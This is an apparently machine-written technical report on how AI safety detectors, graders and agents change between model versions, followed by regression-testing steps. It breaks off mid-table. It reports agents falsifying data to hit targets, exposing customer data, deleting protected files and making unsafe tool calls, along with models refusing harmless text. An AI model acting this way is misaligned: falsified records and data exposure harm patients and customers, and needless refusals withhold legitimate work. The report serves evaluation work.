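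A filter that flags at random can get a fairly high F1 score here. The test set has roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so random flags would be right about half the time. On GDPR, Llama Guard 3's F1 and sensitivity together imply a precision of about 49%. Its flags therefore carried almost no information, and Llama Guard 4 lost little by dropping most of them. The meaningful decline came earlier, from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 3, since Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of the violations with a precision of about 69%. Llama Guard 2's leads in finance and law mean little, because by the same calculation about half of its flags there were wrong.

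Other series improved more consistently. The first version of MD-Judge, a guard model from the research group OpenSafetyLab, had an F1 below 10 in most domains, and the second scored between 56 and 89. OpenAI's newer moderation service, omni-moderation, beat the older text-moderation in all twelve columns. The score on cybersecurity rose from 0.8 to 59.1, though omni-moderation still scored below 27 on social media.

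On hate speech alone, OpenAI's two services seem to be about equally good. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) ran both on model-written texts that people had labelled as hateful or not, and each reached an F1 of 0.838. Both scores are a little high because the researchers had chosen the best threshold for each service on the same texts. Omni-moderation's F1 fell steeply on either side of its best threshold, so a platform that switched to it but kept its old numerical threshold could have seen a decline despite the equal scores.

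### Why a refusal rate is not a detection rate

Counting how often a model refuses is a convenient way for researchers outside the AI companies to follow changes in moderation, because it requires no labelled examples. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. About every two weeks they asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to repeat each page, and every week they sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the service that runs omni-moderation. From July to September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, while the endpoint flagged 2.4%.

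Models also changed their behaviour while their names stayed the same. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the endpoint showed no such rise. A day later, GPT-5 began refusing two of the ten pages on abortion, having refused none before. OpenAI had not announced either change.

With so few pages per topic, chance can change these percentages a lot. Dai and colleagues therefore reran some of the abortion pages 100 times each with GPT-4.1. The model refused one page 75 times, though it had never refused that page in the regular runs. They still concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, but a single run would not have reliably shown how often the model refused that page.

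Nearly all of the fall in refusals, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5, comes from fewer complaints about the length of the text. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%, so the fall is not evidence that GPT-5 flags less for other reasons. GPT-4.1's complaints about length were also unreliable, since it repeated hundreds of articles longer than one it had refused as too long.

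A detection rate can only be measured on cases with known problems. The Wikipedia pages had no such labels, and as ordinary encyclopaedia text they contained few real violations. The study also asked models to repeat text rather than detect problems in it. A model can recognise that a page is about suicide and still repeat it, because the page is harmless in context. The same model might flag every patient message that mentions suicide if asked to check for it. GPT-5 sometimes left out or replaced parts of a text without openly refusing, and the study didn't count these replies as refusals.

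The endpoint's 2.4% is closer to a detector's output because the endpoint returns actual flags, but on this material it mostly reflects false alarms. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the flagged content, including a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

### Newer models as safety graders

Many safety evaluations use a language model as the grader because people are too slow or expensive. If the grader changes, the scores can change even when the replies stay the same.

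Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, found a large decline between model generations. Their benchmark covers everyday hazards at home, on the road, in sport and elsewhere. Each case pairs a question with a photograph. In one, someone asks whether a potted plant improves a room, and the photograph shows the plant on an air conditioner that could shake it loose. A reply to a dangerous case counts as correct only if it identifies and explains the danger. To choose a grader, the researchers had three people label a sample of replies and compared four OpenAI models' labels with the majority vote.

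| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with people | 93.85% | 83.25% | 92.75% | 83.50% |
| F1 | 94.83 | 87.21 | 93.95 | 87.10 |

GPT-5 disagreed with people nearly three times as often as GPT-4o did. The gap was almost the same for the small models, so model size is unlikely to explain it. The researchers kept GPT-4o as their grader.

If the F1 scores are for one of two labels, as is usual, they imply that GPT-5 found about as many true cases of that label as GPT-4o did. Its additional errors would then all be cases where it wrongly gave that label. We can't tell from the figures which label it was, but errors in one direction suggest a shifted threshold, which is usually easier to fix than a grader that has become worse at telling good replies from bad ones.

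### The relevance-judging study

The most detailed study of graders across versions comes from web search. Developers test search engines using thousands of relevance judgements, which rate how well a passage answers a query. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model, testing successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. They compared each model's grades with the 0-to-3 grades people had given for two search competitions in 2019 and 2020.

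The study used two prompts. With the direct prompt, UMBRELA, the grader reads an explanation of the criteria and a list of steps to follow, then gives a grade. With the rubric prompt, EXAM, the grader rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage answers each of several questions about the query, and those ratings determine the grade. The oldest model in each family wrote the questions, and every later version used the same ones.

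This table gives the share of grades that exactly matched the human grade on the 2019 data, for some of the upgrades:

| Upgrade | Direct prompt | Rubric prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano to GPT-5.4 Nano | 41.0% → 51.1% | 44.2% → 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 52.1% → 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 52.3% |
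| Qwen 2.5 (7B) to Qwen 3 (8B) | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) to Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 42.8% → 36.1% | 15.2% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) to Llama 3.1 (8B) | 23.0% → 35.9% | 14.1% → 31.1% |

GPT-5 Mini was much worse than GPT-4o Mini under the direct prompt but better under the other. The decline under the direct prompt spans several releases. GPT-4.1 Mini, released between the two, scored 45.8%, and the later GPT-5.4 Mini scored 35.1%. Scores fell steadily on the 2020 data too. Llama 3.1 clearly improved on Llama 3 here, although it did very badly on the Swedish doctors' exam because it refused most questions.

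Random variation is unlikely to explain changes this large. The researchers ran the Gemini Flash models three times on the 2019 data, and exact-match scores varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. They didn't repeat the GPT runs.

Exact match is a harsh measure, because it counts a 2 where people gave a 3 as a complete miss. The study also measured the correlation between the model's grades and the human ones, where 1 is perfect. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the correlation fell only from 0.609 to 0.557 under the direct prompt. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, it rose slightly, from 0.535 to 0.547, while exact match dropped by 15 points. Both newer models could still tell better passages from worse ones about as well as before, but they gave them different grades than the older models did. A deployer who looked only at exact match might discard a grader that mostly needed new cut-offs.

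Yu and colleagues also counted negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Under the direct prompt, the upgrade from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini had a negative flip rate of 28.0%. The researchers describe this as over a quarter of the older model's correct judgements, but a loss that small couldn't have lowered exact match by 20 points. The figure must be a share of all judgements, which means GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right.

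Negative flips also occurred where the average improved. Under the rubric prompt, GPT-5 Mini got 11.5% of judgements wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right, but it corrected a larger number of GPT-4o Mini's errors. Small updates had lower rates of negative flips, such as 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash under the direct prompt.

### How the newer graders went wrong

To find out why judgements got worse, the researchers looked at the Gemini Flash series. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the old and new models' written reasoning for each negative flip in the 2019 data and asked it to identify the main fault. This covered 4,933 flips under the direct prompt and 6,854 under the rubric prompt. The most common faults were:

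| Fault in the newer model's judgement | Direct prompt | Rubric prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave one detail or keyword too much weight | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| Read the criteria too strictly | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| Gave a slightly relevant passage a zero | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| Reasoned soundly, then gave a grade that contradicted it | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Gave too much credit for a passing mention | 2.3% | 14.2% |
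| Matched words instead of meaning | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Invented a requirement or some content | 4.2% | 7.9% |

Excessive strictness (the second and third rows combined) explains about 15% of the flips under the direct prompt and 42% under the rubric prompt. Asking a model to work through a list of questions seems to have made it more likely to mark passages down for whatever they lacked. But the rubric also led to the opposite error, giving a passage credit just for mentioning the topic.

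These diagnoses are less certain than the scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash was judging its own series, including its own mistakes, and the researchers checked only 50 of its verdicts by hand. They also didn't diagnose the GPT models, so we don't know whether strictness caused GPT-5 Mini's decline.

Relevance judging has lower stakes than safety detection. A wrong relevance grade might slightly distort a comparison of search engines, whereas a missed overdose can kill someone. Relevance is also a matter of degree, and the study used mostly small, cheap models. GPT-5 Mini's loss of nearly half of its correct answers in this study is therefore no reason to expect the same loss in a medication checker.

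A fixed prompt can produce different decisions with new weights in this setting too. Suppose a platform asks a model to rate the severity of each post from 0 to 3 and removes everything rated 2 or higher. If a new version reads the severity criteria more strictly and gives a 1 to posts that used to get a 2, the platform will stop removing them, even if the model still ranks posts in the right order. A grade that contradicts the model's own sound reasoning would do similar damage, because the parser records only the number. A version that does well with someone else's prompt might still do badly with the platform's own.

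### When a new release changes little

Not every new release changes a grader much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. On the three sets of paired answers, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. A fall like GPT-5 Mini's would have been obvious, but the results don't prove that the releases were equivalent.

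The same study also compared models by size instead of release date, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on one set of deliberately tricky pairs rose from 46% to 62% between the two smallest models. Gains among the larger models were smaller and less regular, and on two of the four datasets the largest model scored slightly below the smallest.

Graders with similar accuracy can still be biased by the order in which they see two answers. When the researchers swapped the order, MiniMax-M2.7, the newest MiniMax release, changed its verdict on 14.7% of the tricky pairs. The other MiniMax releases changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%, so M2.7 had not reduced this bias. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32%.

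Asking the same grader several times and taking a majority vote helped little. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy on the tricky pairs rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem with MiniMax. If a new grader is wrong about a certain kind of reply, more votes will mostly repeat the error, and finding it requires human labels.

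## Software flaws and agent conduct across versions

Software teams use language models to look for flaws in code and in the written requirements behind it. They also let models write code and carry out whole tasks as agents, where the model's own conduct matters rather than its ability to spot flaws in other people's work. Over a year or more, newer versions have mostly improved in both roles, but several upgrades were worse than the versions they replaced.

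### Flaws in requirements

A requirement is a sentence that tells engineers what a system must do. If it is ambiguous or wrong and nobody notices, the fault goes into the design, where it costs far more to fix. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, tested five OpenAI and five Anthropic models on 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three evaluators had agreed which requirements were ambiguous, incomplete, unnecessary and so on. This produced 117 yes-or-no entries, about 30 of them real flaws. Each model checked the requirements 100 times with the same prompt, and these are the medians for OpenAI's models:

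| Model | Released | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 25% |

GPT-4o's 15% false-alarm rate probably means that it answered "no issues" for all 13 requirements. Every requirement had at least one flaw, so the study counted that answer as a false alarm, and 13 such answers among 87 clean entries would give 15%. If so, GPT-4o raised no false alarms in the usual sense, and the true rise with GPT-5 was larger than nine points.

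From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, sensitivity fell by 17 points while the false alarm rate stayed about the same, so a stricter threshold can't explain this later decline. GPT-5.5 flagged 30% of the flawed entries and 25% of the clean ones, so a flag was only weak evidence of a flaw.

Anthropic's models improved more steadily. Sensitivity rose from 3% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 33% with Opus 4.7, with one small drop in between. Opus 4.7 also had a lower false alarm rate than Sonnet 4.6 (11% against 20%), so it was better at telling flawed entries from clean ones. But it never flagged an unnecessary requirement in 100 runs, and in the median run it missed 89% of incorrect requirements. Detecting either kind of flaw requires knowing what the system is for, whereas ambiguity often shows in the wording.

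The researchers repeated the test on 20 requirements that engineering students had written in 20 minutes, which contained many obvious flaws. GPT-5 again beat GPT-5.5, by 61% to 53%. But GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 (42%), reversing their order on the first set. GPT-5.5's F1 score implies that about 95% of its flags were correct. Both the versions' scores and the order of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 depended on the material tested.

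Sensitivity also varied between runs of the same version, from 13% to 63% for GPT-5.5 on the space station requirements, so a team that ran each version once could easily have picked the wrong one. Even the median varied slightly when Shefa and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through two batches of 100 at the same temperature. It was 40% in one batch and 37% in the other.

### Vulnerabilities in code

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) collected code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT, ran four conventional scanning tools on it and confirmed by hand which warnings were correct. In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of 32 confirmed vulnerabilities (56%). In September 2025, GPT-4.1 found 46 of 56 (82%), Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 (80%) and GPT-5 found 44 (79%).

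The two tests used different sets of flaws, but 28 flaws appear in both:

| Model | Found (of 28) | GPT-4o's finds that it missed | GPT-4o's misses that it found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 16 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 4 | 9 |

The improvement remains when the models are compared on the same flaws, though it is a little smaller than in the headline figures. For GPT-5 it is also uncertain, because two equally good models would show a split of nine to four or wider about a quarter of the time.

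GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 performed too similarly on the 56 flaws to tell which was better. GPT-5 missed four flaws that GPT-4.1 found, and found two that GPT-4.1 missed. Three of those four were memory-buffer errors filed under the same pair of codes. Only four flaws had that pair of codes, and GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.1 each found all of them. Three misses are too few to prove a weakness, especially since GPT-5 caught other buffer errors with slightly different codes. A team that works mainly in C should still include plenty of these errors in its own test.

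A bigger problem is that the study gives no false alarm rate. On one harmless line that prints a log message, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 each reported four kinds of weakness, and GPT-4.1 reported at least three problems. Some of the gain since GPT-4o could therefore come from a lower threshold for reporting a flaw. The study may also understate the newer models' ability, because models got no credit for finding flaws that the scanning tools had missed.

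Testing how well a model exploits software flaws is a poor substitute for testing how well it finds them, which is the ability a company needs in a code reviewer. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

### Writing secure code

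Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, studied the code that models write themselves. They gave 32 models from seven families 119 short programming tasks, 100 times each. One set of tests checked whether each program worked and another checked whether it was secure. The prompts didn't mention security. The researchers measured the gap between the two results:

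gap = (share of programs that work) − (share that work and are secure)

They also calculated the gap for 50 attempts, which is the share of tasks where 50 attempts would include a working program but no secure one. The table shows how many percentage points the gap changed from the oldest of each family's three main models. A minus sign means it narrowed, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

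| Family | Middle model, one attempt | Newest model, one attempt | Middle model, 50 attempts | Newest model, 50 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | −20.5* | −17.5* | −18.1* | −14.8* |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 | −9.4* | −11.4* | −16.0* |
| MiniMax | +1.0 | −5.6* | −0.2 | −8.5* |
| Qwen | +0.5 | −5.0* | +7.4* | −3.3 |
| Z.ai | −1.4 | −4.6* | +4.2* | −7.7* |
| Moonshot | +0.5 | −3.7* | +3.6* | not significant |
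| Google | −6.5* | −2.7 | −11.4* | −10.7* |

Every family's gap narrowed significantly by its newest model on at least one of the two measures, but no gap closed. With one attempt, the remaining gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's models improved more than the small change in the gap suggests. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Subtracting the gap from each figure shows that the share both working and secure rose from about 38% to 66%. Among working programs alone, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%, so a developer who upgraded got much safer code on average.

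An individual upgrade could make results worse. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the 50-attempt gap widened at the middle model before narrowing again. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest small model in the study, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 worst kinds of weakness. In one task, the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek replaced a plain text search with a more general method that is riskier with untrusted input. So an upgrade can add a weakness by making a program more capable than the task required.

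Some weaknesses barely improved. Nearly every model in every generation failed to clean up text before putting it in a log or web header.

Santos de Moura and colleagues set out to extend an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, which used the same tasks and found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude Sonnet but not for Llama. The GPT results were very similar in the two studies, with the one-attempt gap falling from 36 to 14 points in the earlier study and from 30 to 13 in the later one. However, the tasks are older than most of the models, so some newer models may have been trained on them. That could exaggerate the improvement but wouldn't explain the regressions.

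### Agents under pressure to hit a target

An agent can do harm directly, because it runs commands and changes files. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to reach a performance target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

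Each scenario comes in two versions, one that demands the target and one that only makes it attractive, so each model gets up to 80 runs. Four language models grade the agent's actions from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as misconduct. A model's grade of its own run is left out. The researchers compared nine pairs of older and newer models:

| Upgrade | Misconduct rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
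| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen 3 30B to 3.6 27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 (0905) to K2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM-4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
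| Qwen 3 Max to 3.6 Max | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Five rates fell and four rose, but only the Grok and GPT changes are clearly larger than chance. The average grades are more favourable. They fell clearly for GLM (from 1.96 to 0.92), MiniMax and Gemini, and rose clearly only for Grok. GLM-5.1 broke the rules about as often as GLM-4.6, as far as 80 runs can show, but its violations were less serious.

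The benchmark also shows that a model can recognize misconduct and still commit it. Grok 4.20 had the worst conduct in the test, but when the researchers asked it to grade its own runs, it flagged 46 of the 49 that the other graders had counted as misconduct. It might therefore be a good detector of rule-breaking.

### Coding agents facing hidden risks

Results from a second benchmark are much more encouraging. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 212 software tasks that each contained a risk, such as leaking private data or deleting protected files. The risk came either from the user's request or from material the agent encountered while working. Automatic checks of files, records and server logs determined whether harm had occurred.

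Each task had a harmless twin that required similar work. The researchers ran both four times and counted a task only if the agent completed the twin every time. They marked a task as harmful if even one of its four runs was harmful. They repeated this with several harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, which are programs that give a model its tools and standing instructions.

For two upgrades, the published counts give the full comparison on the same combinations of task and harness:

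| | Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | Qwen 3.5 27B to 3.8 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combinations compared | 719 | 812 |
| Harmful with the old version | 56% | 86% |
| Harmful with the new version | 25% | 48% |
| Harmful only with the old version | 227 | 310 |
| Harmful only with the new version | 7 | 5 |

GPT improved less. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of harmful tasks fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the harness, but was still at least 56% in every harness.

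Differences in settings between some versions probably explain little of this. With the simplest harness, Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning and Opus 4.8 ran with it. But in a separate check on Opus 4.8, turning reasoning on (which also changed the temperature) lowered the share of harmful runs only from 27% to 23%. In Claude Code, which requested high-effort reasoning from both models, the share of harmful tasks fell from 52.8% with Opus 4.6 to 20.9% with Opus 4.8.

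The harness can matter as much as an upgrade. GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks with the simplest harness and 77.0% with Codex, which tells the model to keep going until it has solved the problem. In one run, Kimi K3 recognised that a change would expose customer data and considered pausing, but went ahead because it took the harness's instructions to rule out asking. A company that upgrades the model and the harness together can't tell which changed the agent's behaviour.

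### Why the two benchmarks disagree

ODCV-Bench and V3AST-Bench don't directly contradict each other, because they have no pair of versions in common. ODCV-Bench compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.5, while V3AST-Bench compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models could have become worse by GPT-5.5 and then partly recovered. V3AST-Bench also didn't test Grok models, which regressed the most in ODCV-Bench. Claude Opus improved in both, but Opus 4.5 had so little misconduct in ODCV-Bench that its successor had little room to improve.

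The benchmarks also test different things. In ODCV-Bench, the agent usually knows the rule and has to accept missing its target. In V3AST-Bench, it often has to notice a danger in otherwise ordinary material, and better understanding should help with that. Consistent with this, Opus 4.8's gain was about twice as large for risks in the surrounding material (40.4 points) as for risks in the user's request (20.6 points).

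Greater ability can also make cheating easier. In ODCV-Bench, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models misbehaved in ten cases where the smaller one did not, and the reverse happened in four. The researchers traced this to the larger model examining its tools more closely and finding settings it could exploit. But among the Qwen 3.6 models, the larger one was safer in 13 cases and worse in one, so more cheating from a more capable model is only a possibility to test for.

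ODCV-Bench's scoring could also make a successor look worse. An agent too confused to finish usually scores below 3, which counts as safe, so a more capable version might show more misconduct simply because it finishes more runs. V3AST-Bench largely avoids this by requiring success on the harmless twin. But unfinished runs would be a poor explanation for the GPT regression, because GPT-5.1's average grade was only 0.39, which means most of its runs were clean rather than bungled.

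V3AST-Bench gives stronger evidence for the pairs it covers because it includes far more comparisons and doesn't rely on language models as graders. ODCV-Bench covers more families, and its two clear regressions show that the next version won't necessarily behave better. Tests like ODCV-Bench would be more useful to a company whose agents work towards sales or recruitment targets, and V3AST-Bench to one whose agents handle unfamiliar code.

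### Better text, worse actions

An upgrade can improve a model on one safety measure and make it worse on another. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 on written answers and on tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written answers below the pass mark | 17.0% | 9.4% |
| Unsafe tool calls, no guardrail | 8.0% | 16.8% |
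| Unsafe tool calls, each call checked first | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| Unsafe tool calls, checked and plan revised | 4.4% | 14.0% |

The first row counts answers that scored below 7 out of 10 overall on eight qualities, including transparency and inclusivity as well as safety, so it doesn't measure unsafe text alone. It understates GPT-5.3's advantage because GPT-5.2 returned too few usable answers on customer support and on programming, the hardest subject. On the four subjects that both models completed, the average failure rate was about 15% for GPT-5.2 and 5% for GPT-5.3.

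Yet GPT-5.3 made unsafe tool calls about twice as often, so a company that chose between these versions by their written answers would have picked the more dangerous agent. Verma and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's focus on agentic coding made the model more likely to use tools for both good and bad purposes.

The guardrail, the software that checks the agent's actions, was also less effective after the upgrade. Checking each call and having the agent revise its plan cut GPT-5.2's unsafe rate by almost half, but GPT-5.3's by only about a sixth. The weak result with GPT-5.3 is fairly credible because the researchers build and distribute this guardrail and so have a reason to present it favourably. A company that had tested the guardrail with GPT-5.2 would need to test it again after switching to GPT-5.3.

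## How to rerun the evaluation when the model changes

Software developers rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to a program to check that whatever worked before still works. They call this regression testing, and a deployer can test a safety detector in much the same way. But a language model may answer the same input differently from one run to the next, and almost every upgrade turns some right answers into wrong ones, so one failed test means less than it would in ordinary software.

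### A toxicity filter across five models

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) was an early attempt to adapt regression testing to language models. It used five GPT-3.5 models to filter toxic text. OpenAI had already scheduled four of the five for retirement, and it had changed the model behind the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` with no sign visible to developers.

The researchers tried four prompts. One simply asked for the label "toxic" or "non-toxic", one put that instruction after the text, one described toxicity in detail, and one added two worked examples. They used 1,000 internet comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub, 74 of them toxic. This table gives the accuracy for two of the prompts:

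| Model | Comments, detailed prompt | Comments, prompt with examples | GitHub, detailed prompt | GitHub, prompt with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-002 (March 2022) | 86.1% | 82.2% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93.8% | 93.3% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 (March 2023) | 91.5% | 73.3% | 86.8% | 81.6% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 (June 2023) | 92.8% | 77.4% | 85.6% | 77.6% |
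| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (September 2023) | 73.3% | 82.0% | 77.0% | 79.3% |

There were 80 comparisons, one for each move from an older model to a newer one with a given prompt and test set. Accuracy fell in 59% of them, usually by more than five points. The best prompt also changed. On the comments, the detailed prompt did best with the first four models but then scored 8.7 points below the prompt with examples. Ma and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep their old prompts, since an earlier one may work best with a later model.

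The move from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the comments by about 12 points, averaged over the four prompts, and lowered it on GitHub by about 17. The researchers suspect a change in training. Whatever the cause, a stricter threshold would produce this pattern, because flagging less helps when 96% of the texts are clean and hurts when 43% are toxic. (A filter that never flagged anything would have scored 95.9% on the comments, better than every model and prompt in the study.)

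About 11% of individual answers went from right to wrong in an upgrade, and even upgrades that raised accuracy nearly always had at least one such answer. If each case were a separate pass-or-fail test, almost every upgrade would fail. But overall accuracy can hide a loss, as it did in the hospital example. Ma and colleagues recommend testing slices, which are groups of cases with something in common, and failing an upgrade when a slice's score falls by more than a set margin.

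On GitHub, 90% of the regressions, or newly wrong answers, were on toxic discussions. Toxicity aimed at someone's code made up 22% of the toxic discussions but 33% of the regressions among them, and severe toxicity made up 54% of the discussions and 67% of the regressions. Only about 16 discussions involved toxicity aimed at code, so this is only a lead to follow up. Checking only borderline cases would have missed 64% of the regressions, because the model gave the same answer to them in all 20 repeated runs.

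These models are obsolete, but newer ones show the same mixture of gains and losses. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three public benchmarks. In every comparison, the newer model did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. Even where the average score rose, the newer model did worse on 4% to 8% of the questions.

### Step 1: Record the running detector

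The hospital from the earlier example should start by writing down the exact snapshot its detector uses, the prompt, all the settings (including those left at their defaults), the parser's code and the threshold. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) recommends also recording the hardware and the numerical precision of the weights, because both can affect the output.

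Some detectors pass each case through several prompts, for example one that sorts the letters by type and another that looks for errors. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends rechecking each prompt separately when the model changes.

The hospital can test the record by rebuilding the detector from it, running a few hundred past letters through the rebuilt detector and comparing the flags with those in its logs. A few differences are normal. If there are many more than between two runs of the rebuilt detector, the record is missing something. The hospital should also save the old version's full replies, because they will be the only baseline left after the provider retires the snapshot.

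### Step 2: Build a fixed set of cases

The hospital should take the cases from its own letters and test every version on the same ones. A random sample contains few errors, so the hospital needs to add known ones. With 50 errors in the set, each miss lowers sensitivity by two points, and a group of five errors is too small to show much. Rare and severe errors, such as tenfold overdoses, need their own groups with enough cases in each. Adding errors changes accuracy and precision, but sensitivity and the false alarm rate remain usable if the added errors resemble those the hospital normally sees.

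If the hospital takes all the known errors from letters that the old version flagged, the old version will score close to 100% and the new one can only match it or do worse. Adding errors that pharmacists found on their own, errors from incident reports and errors from a hand-checked random sample helps to correct this.

The clean letters should be hard to tell from the faulty ones. A letter with a high dose that is right for an unusual patient tests the detector better than a letter that mentions no drugs. Cheng and colleagues left out reports with more than one type of error, about 12% of their candidates, to keep the labels simple. A hospital should include letters with several types of error, since the detector will have to check them in practice.

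The set also needs cases for things the prompt never mentions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 60 requirements on writing tasks such as travel advice, sometimes including each requirement in the prompt and sometimes leaving it out. When they moved between releases of GPT-4o and Llama 3, scores fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of the requirements when the prompt left them out, nearly twice the share when it included them. A medication checker that catches wrong doses for children without being asked to might stop catching them after an upgrade.

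A few cases are serious enough to test individually, despite the general argument for slices. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends a small, fixed set of test cases that covers the main uses and past failures. Developers would rerun it whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change.

Old test cases can favour the new version if it saw them during training (contamination), as may have happened with the secure-coding tasks. Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by using internal hospital reports. The hospital can also include letters written after the new model's training data ends. If the new version does better than the previous one on the old letters but not on the recent ones, contamination is a possible reason.

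### Step 3: Have experts label the cases

Experts should label the letters before they see any model's output, because a confident explanation from a model can sway them. Before any model ran in Cheng and colleagues' study, two senior doctors labelled each report independently, and a third decided when they couldn't agree. If the experts often disagree, the definition of an error is probably too vague, and the hospital should fix it before comparing versions.

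Some labels will still be wrong, as Cortico found when it audited its medical benchmark. It is fairer to have experts recheck every case where either version disagrees with the label, not just the cases that the new version got "wrong". If they rechecked only those, every correction would raise the new version's score, and the old version's score would get no such help. The experts also recheck a random sample of the cases where both versions agree with the label, and they aren't told which version gave which answer. The hospital then rescores both versions against the corrected labels.

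### Step 4: Run three arms

The evaluation compares three setups on the same cases: the old version as it stands, the new version with nothing else changed, and the new version with a prompt tuned for it.

| Comparison | What differs | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
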